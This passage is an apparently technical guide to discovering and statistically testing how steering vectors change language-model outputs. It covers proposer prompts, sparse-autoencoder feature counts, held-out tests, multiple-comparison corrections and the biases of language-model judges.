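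A simple classifier used the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which answer. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the pairs the classifier got wrong, along with the existing axes, and asked for new axes. They usually ran three rounds and found little further improvement beyond three to five.

They compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, using real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chat models. On pairs not used in the search, the classifier told the models apart with 68.7% accuracy after one round and 80.3% after three. A fixed list of ten common differences, which GPT-4o had written without seeing any answers, reached 72.1%. Since such a list did better than the first round and takes only one prompt to write, it is worth adding to the candidates for any steering vector.

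#### What axes add and what VibeCheck missed

An axis can describe a difference of degree that a yes-or-no description would miss. If every unsteered answer is friendly and every steered answer is a little friendlier, "The answer is friendly" has a validity of zero, but a judge comparing each pair of answers could still find the steered one friendlier nearly every time. Axes also tend to be broad. One of the ten axes that VibeCheck found for Llama-3-70B ran from passively providing information to encouraging interaction, for example by posing questions. In the running example, such an axis would suggest what kind of change to look for, but someone would still have to work out that the steered answers end with a question.

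Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on questions that both ChatGPT and people had answered, to see what it overlooks. In earlier work, 200 annotators had studied these answers and listed ten characteristic differences. VibeCheck found most of them, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers, but missed two. One was that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The other was that it sticks to the literal question, while people wander to related subjects or respond to what the questioner seems to mean.

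The researchers attribute this to the proposer, since both differences involve weaknesses of GPT models themselves. Another likely reason is that neither difference is visible from the wording alone. A proposer has to know the truth to notice an invented fact, and has to think about why someone asked to notice a missed hint. For the same reason, it could easily miss that a steering vector made a model slightly less accurate.

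#### The second round when an effect is small

Sending misclassified pairs back to the proposer works well when two models differ in many ways, but it can make the results worse when the effect is small. In the running example, we expect only the steered answer to end with a question in about 41 of the 200 discovery pairs, only the unsteered answer to do so in about 21, and both or neither to do so in the rest. A classifier given the correct description gets the 41 right, gets the 21 wrong, and has to guess on the rest. It will misclassify about 90 pairs, or 45%, even though there is nothing left to discover.

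Those 90 pairs are also a biased selection. They include all 21 pairs where only the unsteered answer ends with a question, and none of the 41 where only the steered answer does. A proposer that looks for further differences there may well report that *unsteered* answers end with questions, or invent a related claim, such as that they are more curious. It is safer to run the second search only on the 139 pairs that the description doesn't separate.

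### Counting labeled features instead

A proposer in any of these systems has to find a difference and describe it at the same time. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) separated these two tasks in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) became active. The SAE had 65,536 features, 61,521 of them already labeled. A feature counted as present in a text if it was active on at least one token. For each feature, they subtracted the share of texts containing it in one set from the share in the other.

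This resembles Chalnev and colleagues' measurement on steered texts, but it uses how often a feature occurs instead of its average activation, and it also produces descriptions in words. For each of the 200 features with the largest differences, a language model read texts that activated the feature and texts that didn't, then wrote a new label. Another prompt condensed these labels into at most ten candidate descriptions, and a judge checked how often each was true of the texts in each set.

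#### How the SAE reader compares with a proposer

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two versions of a proposer adapted from earlier work by Dunlap and others. Both versions had a language model list the differences for each request separately. One then summarized the lists, and the other grouped similar differences and labeled the groups. Generating candidates this way required language models to process two to eight times as much text as the SAE method did. The candidates from the SAE also showed larger differences on average when the judge checked them.

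More of the SAE candidates also held up in comparisons of one model with several others. For example, the share of answers that invited further interaction was 46 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for the other models. In a comparison of a fine-tuned model with its original, the SAE found nonsensical uses of words like "nobody" and "everybody", which were 8.6 points more common after fine-tuning. The language models tended to report broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning.

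The researchers think the proposers lose information when they compress hundreds of observations into a short list. If a language model mentions a closing question in one pair, "engagement" in another and "an offer of help" in a third, the three notes may never be added together. An SAE has a fixed set of features, so the same feature in different texts is automatically counted as the same thing. This difference matters most for small effects.

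When the differences between two sets of text were obvious, prompting GPT-5 to read both sets and name the main difference worked about as well as using the SAE, or better. The researchers tested both methods on movie descriptions from different genres and on chat answers rewritten in different tones. They scored each finding against the known answer, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. GPT-5 averaged 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones, while the SAE averaged 0.75 and 0.80.

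#### When the order of the texts matters

Jiang and colleagues also tested how stable a language model's findings are when it reads many texts at once. They hid 10 texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and asked the model for correlations between properties. They then shuffled the 1,000 texts and asked again, ten times in all. Even at temperature 0, the model found the hidden combinations only in some orders. The SAE method recovered them.

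This is a warning about long prompts, but the task was to find a rare pattern within one set of texts, not a difference between two sets. A difference that affects one answer in ten is also much less rare than a pattern in ten texts out of a thousand. The order of the pairs may therefore have less influence when comparing two sets, and shuffling them and running the prompt again is an easy way to check.

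#### Using an SAE reader on steered text

The reader must run without the steering vector, or its activations will contain the vector itself as well as the vector's effect on the text. The compute savings depend on the number of vectors. They may be modest for one vector, but with a thousand vectors and the same prompts, the reader needs to process the unsteered answers only once.

The method can miss an effect if the SAE has no suitable feature for it. It also ignores where in the text a feature is active. In the running example, a feature for question marks would be active in any answer with a rhetorical question in the middle, so the difference would look smaller than it is.

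Counting thousands of features also turns up many accidental differences. Suppose 1,000 of the features each appear in about half of all answers and the vector affects none of them. With 200 steered and 200 unsteered answers, about 20 of these features will be at least 10 percentage points more common in the steered set by chance. The features at the top of the list are therefore candidates that need testing, just like a proposer's suggestions.

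### One large prompt or many batches

Many current models could read all 200 discovery pairs in a single prompt. This gives the proposer the best evidence, about 60 closing questions against 40. But the proposer would have to roughly count a property across 400 answers without being told which property to count, and the shuffling experiment suggests that it may not do this reliably.

Ten batches of 20 pairs are easier to read, but each contains less evidence. More steered than unsteered answers will end with a question in about seven of the ten batches, but the difference will be three or more in only about four. A proposer that reports every difference of that size would suggest closing questions about four times, while any particular chance difference would usually appear only once or twice. How often a candidate recurs is therefore useful when merging the lists, but rarity isn't a reason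 to discard one, because an effect on one kind of request may appear in only one batch.

Grouping similar requests into the same batch makes such an effect easier to see. In a batch of 20 requests for advice, an average of 11 steered answers and 7 unsteered ones end with a question, and the chance that the steered count is higher by at least three rises to nearly 70%. The batches should depend only on the requests, because sorting by the answers could create a difference that steering did not cause.

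Similar candidates need merging because proposers produce near-duplicates. For customer reviews, D5 listed rude, unprofessional staff and rude, unhelpful staff as separate findings, and testing both would waste effort. But merging too much is worse than merging too little. If "ends with a question", "offers more help" and "asks about the user's situation" are merged into "is engaging", the most precise candidate is lost. VibeCheck prompts the model to keep the more specific of two similar axes when merging, which is a good rule.

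Repeating the whole process with the pairs in a different order can also help. Dunlap and colleagues note that separate runs of VibeCheck can produce different axes. One can combine the lists from two or three runs, since the next step will test the candidates anyway, but this means more candidates to test.

### Writing the proposer prompt

The prompt shouldn't reveal which answers are steered. If it calls one set "steered", the proposer may list effects commonly associated with steering, such as repetition or exaggerated emotion, rather than differences between the sets. Neutral names like "set A" and "set B" avoid this. The steered answers should be set A in half of the batches, chosen at random, and set B in the others. If the proposer keeps describing set A as more detailed whichever answers it contains, the claim comes from the labels or the order of the texts.

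A few batches can be null comparisons between the two unsteered answers to each discovery prompt, using the same neutral names as the other batches. They give an early impression of how readily the proposer reports differences that aren't there.

Each description should make only one claim. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to write descriptions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, the second about the other group. To prevent this, they blocked the word "group" and cut the output at the first comma or full stop. With current models, an instruction to make only one claim is normally enough.

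Compound descriptions can also make a real effect look smaller. Suppose half of all answers in the running example are friendly, whether or not they end with a question. "The answer is friendly and ends with a question" is then true of 15% of steered answers and 10% of unsteered ones. Its validity is 0.05, half that of the correct description.

A candidate worded as a comparison, such as "more likely to include slang", can't be checked against a single answer, so D5 had a language model rewrite such candidates, in this case as "includes slang". A description also mustn't reveal which set it refers to. When D5 compared reviews of two airlines, one candidate was that a review mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly. This can only be true of reviews of American Airlines, even if the other airline's staff are just as unfriendly.

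A prompt for the running example could read as follows:

> Below are 20 requests to a chat model, each followed by two answers, one from set A and one from set B. The model wrote the two sets under slightly different settings. List up to eight properties that are more common in one set than in the other, including properties that only a minority of the answers have. Consider how the answers begin and end, their layout, tone and content, and anything they leave out. Write each property as one sentence about a single answer, beginning with "The answer" and making only one claim. A reader must be able to check it without seeing any other answer, so do not mention the sets or use comparisons such as "longer" or "friendlier". Do not describe the subject of a particular request. For each property, list the requests where it holds for the answer in set A, and those where it holds for the answer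 in set B.

The lists of requests at the end can be used to check the proposer's claims against the texts. The instruction to include minority properties matters because the correct description is true of only 30% of the steered answers, so a proposer looking for what the answers in a set have in common would miss it.

Suppose set A is the steered set in one batch, and the proposer returns these four candidates:

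| Candidate | Set A | Set B | How it relates to the vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer ends with a question to the user. | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | Correct |
| The answer contains a question mark. | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | True, but too broad, because it includes rhetorical questions |
| The answer offers further help in its last sentence. | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Partly right, but misses questions such as "How old is the fern?" |
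| The answer recommends consulting a professional. | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Wrong |

The wrong candidate sounds as plausible as the correct one and has the same three-answer lead in this batch, but its lead is due to chance. Such recommendations appear in 10% of all answers with or without steering. For a property this common, set A will lead by three or more in about 9% of batches by chance. If a proposer could notice a hundred such properties, about nine would show a lead this large in any given batch.

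## Checking the candidates on new samples, and how many samples that takes

A proposer will nearly always list some differences when asked for them, because two sets of 20 answers differ in many small ways even if the same model wrote both under identical settings. Telling it to report only real differences won't help much, since a single batch contains too little evidence to show which are real.

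In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often untested findings of this kind are false. They had language models search for patterns in the behavior of other models, such as which dishes get a longer recipe in French than in English, or when an image generator favors cats of a certain color. The five search methods ranged from asking the target model about itself to running an agent that chose its own queries and kept a research log. None included a statistical test, so a pattern counted as found when the searching model judged it was there. The researchers then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries. They estimated that 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. These were searches for patterns in one model rather than differences between two sets of text, so the percentages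 may not carry over to steering vectors, but a proposer that reads a few batches of answers also risks reporting false patterns.

### Why the discovery texts can't serve as the test

Scoring every candidate on all 200 discovery pairs, instead of the 20 it came from, reduces the bias toward chance features of those texts but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that a hundred properties each appear in 10% of answers with or without steering. With 200 steered and 200 unsteered answers, the measured difference for each property has a typical random error of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 3 percentage points. The largest measured increase among the hundred properties will be about 7.5 points on average. An ordinary significance test on the same texts would give that increase a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) of about 0.01, yet the expected increase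 for the same property on new texts is zero.

Real differences also tend to look too large in the texts where they were first noticed. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) searched half of a set of questions for properties associated with a model's errors. In that half, the error rate was 67 percentage points higher when an answer required a long chain of table lookups, but in the other half it was only 48 points higher. Of the six differences they confirmed, the three largest shrank on the new questions and the three smallest grew. Held-out samples should therefore be used to estimate the size of an effect as well as to decide whether it exists.

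Held-out samples are a fair test only if nobody adjusts the descriptions to fit them. Someone who sees that "ends with a question" did poorly and changes it to "ends with a question or an offer" needs fresh samples to test the new wording. All texts from one prompt must also go on the same side of the split, because answers to the same prompt are so similar that a description that only reflects a peculiarity of the prompt could otherwise pass. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) splits its texts this way, in a procedure much like the one described here, to compare a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning.

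### Scores for a description

Validity, the score used so far, can be written as

V(h) = mean of T(h, x) over steered texts − mean of T(h, x) over unsteered texts

where h is the description, x is a text, and T(h, x) is 1 if the description is true of the text and 0 if it isn't. In D5, Zhong and colleagues also allowed values in between, to express how certain the human raters were.

Classification accuracy, CA(h), is the average score over all pairs of one steered text and one unsteered text, which can come from different prompts. A pair scores 1 if the description is truer of the steered text, 0 if it is truer of the unsteered one, and ½ if it is equally true of both. In the running example, only the steered text ends with a question in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of pairs, only the unsteered text does in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%, and the other 62% are ties, so CA(h) = 0.24 + 0.62/2 = 0.55. For any yes-or-no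 property, CA(h) = (1 + V(h)) / 2, so the two scores contain the same information. Their information differs only for properties that come in degrees, such as friendliness.

For a related score, the judge rates one text at a time. Pope and colleagues have a language model rate from 0 to 100 how well a text fits the description of one of the two models. They then compute the AUC, which is the probability that a random text from that model gets a higher rating than a random text from the other, counting ties as half. If the judge made no mistakes about closing questions, the AUC would again be 0.55.

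#### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, split the score in two. Their judge sees both answers to one prompt and decides which of them shows the behavior more strongly, or that neither does. With n pairs in total,

frequency f = (pairs where the judge picks a side) / n

accuracy a = (pairs where it picks the expected side) / (pairs where it picks a side)

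In the running example, the steered answer alone ends with a question in 20.25% of same-prompt pairs, and the unsteered answer alone does in 10.25%. If the judge picks a side only in these cases, the frequency f is 30.5% and the accuracy a is 20.25 / 30.5 = 66%. The share of pairs that point the right way minus the share that point the wrong way is f × (2a − 1). Here that is 0.10, the same as the validity.

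Very different traits can share this combined score. The first and last rows below are Kempf and colleagues' own illustration.

| Trait | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and reliable | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Closing question | 30.5% | 66% | 0.10 |
| Common and weak | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

A rare but reliable trait might be a Latin motto that appears in one in ten steered answers and never in unsteered ones. Anyone who sees the motto knows that the text was steered. A common but weak trait might be formality. If one answer in every pair is slightly more formal, and the steered answer is the more formal one 55% of the time, formality helps very little in telling whether a single text was steered.

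The distinction matters most when the important trait is rare. Kempf and colleagues tested the description that a model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful or unethical advice. The description applied to only 3.4% of held-out pairs, but in those pairs it always identified the right model. Its combined score is 0.034, so ranking by that score would put it below many harmless differences in layout.

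Frequency also depends on how the judge treats ties. In about 10% of same-prompt pairs in the running example, both answers end with a question. Kempf and colleagues tell their judge to try several tie-breaking rules before it answers that neither side fits. If the judge picked a side at random in these pairs, the frequency would rise to 40% and the accuracy would fall to 62%, though the combined score would stay at 0.10. Frequencies can therefore be compared only between descriptions judged under the same rules.

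### How many samples a test needs

Suppose first that we have 300 steered and 300 unsteered texts from unrelated prompts, and that exactly 30% and 20% of them end with a question. The test statistic is the difference divided by its typical random error:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.30 × 0.70 / 300 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 300) = 0.10 / 0.0351 ≈ 2.85

If the vector had no effect on closing questions, a z this far from zero in either direction would occur about 0.4% of the time. A single description passes at the usual 0.05 level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, so this one passes.

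A proposer rarely supplies only one candidate, though. If 60 false candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, about three will pass. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale, with a hypothetical automated system that tests 2,000 false hypotheses overnight and gets about a hundred apparent findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 60 candidates, each must pass at 0.05 / 60 = 0.00083, which requires z to be beyond 3.34. The closing question, with z = 2.85, now fails, although the effect is real.

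Even 2.85 is only what an average sample would give. In about half of all samples of this size, z will be lower. To plan a study, one chooses the power, which is the probability that a real effect of a given size passes the test. The number of texts needed on each side is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is the value the test requires (1.96 for one candidate, 3.34 for 60), and z₂ depends on the power (0.84 for 80%). For 30% against 20%, the square bracket is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, and dividing by 0.10² gives 37. One candidate needs 2.80² × 37 ≈ 290 texts per side, and 60 candidates need 4.18² × 37 ≈ 650.

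For a difference of five points, 25% against 20%, the bracket is 0.3475, and dividing by 0.05² gives 139. The test then needs about 1,090 texts per side for one candidate and 2,430 for 60. Halving the difference from ten points to five therefore requires nearly four times as many texts, while going from one candidate to 60 requires a little over twice as many. Even 600 candidates would need only about 840 texts per side for the ten-point difference. It therefore makes sense to test many candidates, but not to expect to detect very small effects.

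Repantis and colleagues simulated small samples by building a single real difference into artificial data, with 55 to 80 examples for the search and about as many for the check. Their procedure confirmed differences of 5 to 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It confirmed differences in 80% of simulations only when they were roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the setup. The procedure found nothing on two public benchmarks, but they conclude that moderate differences could still have been there.

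People usually judge a model's output from far fewer texts. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models on open-ended tasks. They knew that a single output can mislead, and often sampled five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for the range. They needed anywhere from a handful to hundreds before making up their minds. With ten steered and ten unsteered answers in the running example, the steered ones contain more closing questions 60% of the time, equally many 18%, and fewer 22%. With five of each, the chance of seeing the difference reversed was 23%, so doubling the number of answers barely reduces it.

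### What pairing changes

Paired samples call for a different test, because both answers come from the same request. For yes-or-no results, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both answers have the property or neither does. If the vector has no effect, the remaining pairs should split evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. With b pairs where only the steered answer has the property and c where only the unsteered one does,

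z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Among 300 pairs in the running example, we expect about 61 of one kind and 31 of the other, so z = 30 / √92 ≈ 3.13 instead of 2.85. When b + c is small, one should compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which makes it a sign test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) contains a typical example. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed cases under one prompt and 18 of 20 under another, a difference of 15 percentage points. Only five cases changed, four for the better and one for the worse, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 38% of the time.

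A paired study uses the same sample-size formula, but with the square bracket replaced by the share of pairs in which only one answer has the property. In the running example, that share is 0.305, and the bracket it replaces is 0.37. The five-point rows below again assume that only requests for advice are affected.

| Difference | Design | One candidate | 60 candidates (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
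| 30% against 20% | Separate prompts | 290 per side | 650 per side |
| 30% against 20% | Same prompts | 240 pairs | 530 pairs |
| 25% against 20% | Separate prompts | 1,090 per side | 2,430 per side |
| 25% against 20% | Same prompts | 910 pairs | 2,030 pairs |

The saving is modest because most of the variation in whether an answer ends with a question comes from random sampling, which pairing can't remove. Frequency and accuracy are worth separating because traits with equal combined scores can need very different numbers of samples. By the same calculation, the rare, reliable trait needs about 80 pairs to pass a single test with 80% power, and the common, weak one needs about 780.

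With the 500 held-out pairs in the sampling plan and 60 candidates, the closing question has a 76% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold. The plan already includes a second unsteered answer to every held-out prompt. Comparing each steered answer with the average of the two unsteered ones reduces the random error and raises that chance to about 90%, without requiring more steered texts.

#### Several samples from one prompt

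All these calculations assume that each pair comes from a different prompt. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, because they share whatever effect the vector has on that prompt. Suppose steering makes some property more common on some prompts and less common on others, with an average effect of zero, and that the variation within and between prompts is as large as in the running example. If someone generates 50 pairs for each of 10 prompts and treats them as 500 independent pairs, they will calculate a random error of 2.4 points, when the true error is 4.0 points. A test for a general effect at the 0.05 level would then give a false positive 23% of the time.

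The remedy is to average the differences within each prompt and then test the averages, which makes the sample size the number of prompts. Splitting by prompt, as Pope and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. They divided one dataset of only 817 questions into 15 groups and ran up to 400 judgments for each hypothesis within a group. Many of those judgments must be about answers to the same questions, so the p-values for that dataset are probably somewhat too small.

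### Correcting for many candidates

Bonferroni limits the chance that even one false description passes. Someone who wants a list of leads to follow up may accept a few false ones if most of the list is right. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of false descriptions among those that pass, averaged over many repetitions of the study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen limit q. One sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

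p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × q

All candidates up to that rank pass. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies the rule to families of 20 text features. It tests each feature on matched pairs of human and machine texts to see whether one side varies more in over half of the pairs.

Here are invented but plausible results for 60 candidates in the running example, with both limits set at 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.00083 for every candidate.

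| Rank | The answer ... | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with a question to the user | 0.00005 | 0.00083 |
| 2 | invites a reply in its last sentence | 0.0004 | 0.0017 |
| 3 | contains a question mark | 0.0011 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | offers further help in its last sentence | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | asks about the user's situation | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | recommends consulting a professional | 0.021 | 0.0050 |

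Bonferroni keeps two descriptions and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five. In D5, Zhong and colleagues tested 21 findings using Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10%, which let p-values up to about 0.07 pass. Thirteen findings passed, including one that Donald Trump's speeches on immigration refer to illegal immigrants as criminals more often than Barack Obama's do. Its p-value was 0.006, so it would have failed a Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0048.

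The FDR can be misleading when candidates overlap. All five surviving descriptions in the table are consequences of a single change, the closing question. If the false sixth candidate had also passed, only one description in six would have been wrong, but the six would have described just two distinct changes, one of them false. Merging near-duplicates before the test makes the rate more meaningful and leaves fewer candidates to correct for. Dropping candidates that do poorly on the full set of discovery texts also shortens the list. D5, for example, discarded every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001 on the exploration half. If merging and screening leave ten candidates, including the right one, 500 held-out pairs give the right one a 90% chance of passing Bonferroni, up from 76%.

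Overlap also affects the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, which holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. Tests of descriptions of the same texts may not meet either condition. Madras and colleagues therefore use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the description is false, like the money left after a fair bet that started with one dollar. Large values are evidence that the description is true. A version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values works however the tests are related. One can also keep collecting evidence on a promising candidate by multiplying e-values from successive batches of new samples. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch until it passes would produce far too many false findings.

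This flexibility reduces statistical power. One standard conversion turns a p-value into the e-value 1 / (2√p), so the closing question's 0.00005 becomes 71. To be the only one of 60 candidates that passes at 5%, it would need an e-value of 60 / 0.05 = 1,200. Madras and colleagues used a stronger version of the procedure, with half of their queries for the search and half for testing. This reduced the share of false patterns to around their 10% target, but it also found 36% fewer true patterns on average than using all the queries for the search. A refined method, which doesn't require fixing the number of hypotheses in advance, found more true patterns under the same limit.

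### Testing for any difference at all

A two-sample test checks only whether two sets of texts come from the same distribution, which takes one test instead of 60 and requires no descriptions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) argues for testing whole distributions of outputs when an input changes, because one output from before the change and one from after are only two random draws.

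The methods differ in what they measure on each text. *You've Changed* (2025) aims to detect modifications to a model that others can only query. It computes psycholinguistic features of every text and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each feature's distribution in the two sets. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) uses a language model to calculate how probable each text is, adjusts for length, and compares the averages of the two sets.

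Neither method suits the vector in the running example well. An extra question at the end would hardly change the average probability of a text. For a yes-or-no feature such as "ends with a question", the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is the difference in rates, 0.10. With 300 texts per side, the gap must exceed 1.36 × √(2/300) ≈ 0.11 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test narrowly misses an effect that the ordinary comparison of two rates detects.

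We also learn less from such a test with steering vectors, because the vector changes the model's token probabilities and so we already know that the two distributions differ. A positive result means the samples are large enough for the difference to show in the measured features. A negative result is a reason to doubt a proposer's long list of differences, but a narrow effect may still pass a test aimed directly at it.

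### The null comparison

The sampling plan includes two unsteered answers to every discovery and held-out prompt. Comparing one set of unsteered answers with the other provides a null comparison for the entire procedure, from the proposer to the held-out test, and any description that passes the held-out test in this comparison is a false positive.

The number of survivors gives a rough estimate of how many false descriptions to expect in the real comparison. Repantis and colleagues use a formula of this kind for their shuffled data, and it carries over directly:

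estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

L is the number of candidates tested in the real comparison, and R is the number that survive. K and D are the corresponding counts for the null comparison. Suppose 8 of 60 candidates pass at the 0.01 level in the real comparison, and 1 of 50 passes in the null comparison. The estimated false share is then (60 / 50) × 1 / 8 = 15%, or about one of the eight that passed in the real comparison.

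One null comparison gives a very uncertain estimate. A count of 1 is compatible with a long-run average from nearly 0 to 5.6, so the false share could be anywhere from almost nothing to over 80%. Finding no survivors among 50 candidates is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 6%.

Shuffling can produce thousands more null results without generating or judging any more text. Each shuffle swaps the labels "steered" and "unsteered" in a random half of the held-out pairs and recalculates every score from the judge's existing verdicts. Recording the largest score in each shuffle also gives a threshold that a false description exceeds in only 5% of shuffles. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this threshold accounts for overlap between candidates, so it is less strict when many are near-duplicates.

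Repantis and colleagues instead shuffled the yes-or-no properties of their questions to create what they called decoys. They report a property only if few decoys do as well on the search data and the difference also holds up on the held-out half. To measure how often this procedure selects false patterns, they scrambled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern it found was false. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, it selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time before the held-out check and 8.5% of the time after it. Using 1,000 decoys cut these figures to about 10% and 4%. Benjamini–Hochberg did better, at 4.6% and 1.4%, so there is little reason to prefer decoys when an ordinary test is available.

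Shuffling the verdicts doesn't replace a full null comparison, which can also reveal mistakes in the procedure. In a null comparison at the 0.01 level, an average of about 0.5 out of 50 candidates should survive. If six do, something is wrong. For example, near-duplicate prompts may have ended up on both sides of the split, or someone may have counted several answers to one prompt as independent.

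Pope and colleagues came close to a null comparison when they compared a model with a version trained further to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 hypotheses passed in any of three runs, which is good evidence that their procedure doesn't readily produce false positives. The two models do differ, though, and about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed on prompts that asked for the completion of Wikipedia sentences. The procedure could also have missed small effects on the personality prompts. With 200 texts from each model and a correction for 135 hypotheses, a difference of 30% against 20% would have passed only about 15% of the time if it were the only real one.

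## Errors of the language-model judge

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes, but real judges do. If mistakes are equally common on steered and unsteered text, a real difference looks smaller than it is. If they are more common on one side, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist, and collecting more texts only makes the false result look more certain.

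### How errors change the measured difference

Two numbers describe how well a judge checks a yes-or-no description. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of texts with the property that it recognizes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of texts without the property that it correctly rejects, so 1 − q₀ is its false-positive rate. If a share θ of the texts really has the property, the judge will find it in a share

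p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on both sides. The measured rates of closing questions are then

steered: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

unsteered: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.24

The measured difference is now seven points instead of ten. When the judge's error rates are the same for steered and unsteered text, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.7 here. This factor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

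With these rates, testing 60 candidates on separate prompts takes about 1,410 texts per side instead of 650. With the 500 held-out pairs in the sampling plan, the closing question's chance of passing falls from 76% to about 23%. But error rates that are equal on both sides don't produce false findings, because equal true rates still give equal measured rates on average.

Now suppose steering has no effect on closing questions, so the true rate is 20% on both sides, but the judge's false-positive rate is 10% on unsteered text and 15% on steered text. This could happen if steering made the answers chattier and the judge sometimes mistook "Let me know if you'd like more detail" for a question. The measured rates are 24% and 28%, a spurious difference of four percentage points. With 500 texts per side, z is only about 1.4 and the description fails. With 5,000 per side, z is about 4.6 and the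 description passes, even with a correction for 60 candidates.

The null comparison can't detect this problem because both sides are unsteered text, so the judge's error rates are equal. Shuffling the verdicts doesn't help either, since each shuffle treats them as correct. The random-vector samples can reveal the problem if random vectors also make the answers chattier, because the same spurious difference will then appear there.

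*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) averages the scores that six language models from different providers gave to 860 essays on four topics. On a five-point scale, essays about distance learning scored 0.17 points lower than essays about positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). Trained human raters' scores for the same essays did not differ significantly between the topics (p = 0.47). The models had mostly overrated essays about being busy and slightly underrated those about distance learning. If a change of topic can shift a judge's errors this much, a change of style through steering probably can too.

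### Known biases

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests language-model judges for 12 biases and finds that even strong models are susceptible to several. Four biases matter most when a judge compares steered with unsteered text.

#### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may favor one because of its position. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the judge's verdict on the two answers changed. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that, in a test of only 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% and GPT-4.1-mini on 59%.

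These are mostly small or older models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts when the order of the texts was reversed. The smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality, as they usually are with a mild steering vector.

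In the running example, the two answers do not differ in their use of closing questions in 69.5% of pairs. Suppose the judge wrongly picks a side in a fifth of these pairs, and 72% of those wrong picks favor the first answer. If the steered answer always comes first, these errors add 0.695 × 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.28) ≈ 0.06 to the combined score. They would add a similar amount to the score of a false description.

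The usual remedy for order bias is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments. Dunlap and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if a judge's verdict depended on the order. Counting ties this way can hide slight differences of degree. If every steered answer is a little friendlier, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first when the two are close, all the pairs become ties. A null result after swapping may therefore only mean that the judge isn't sensitive enough. Judging one text at a time avoids order bias, but only works for descriptions that are true or false of a single text.

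#### Length

Judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Yang and colleagues tested this by padding answers with a fixed, harmless string. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

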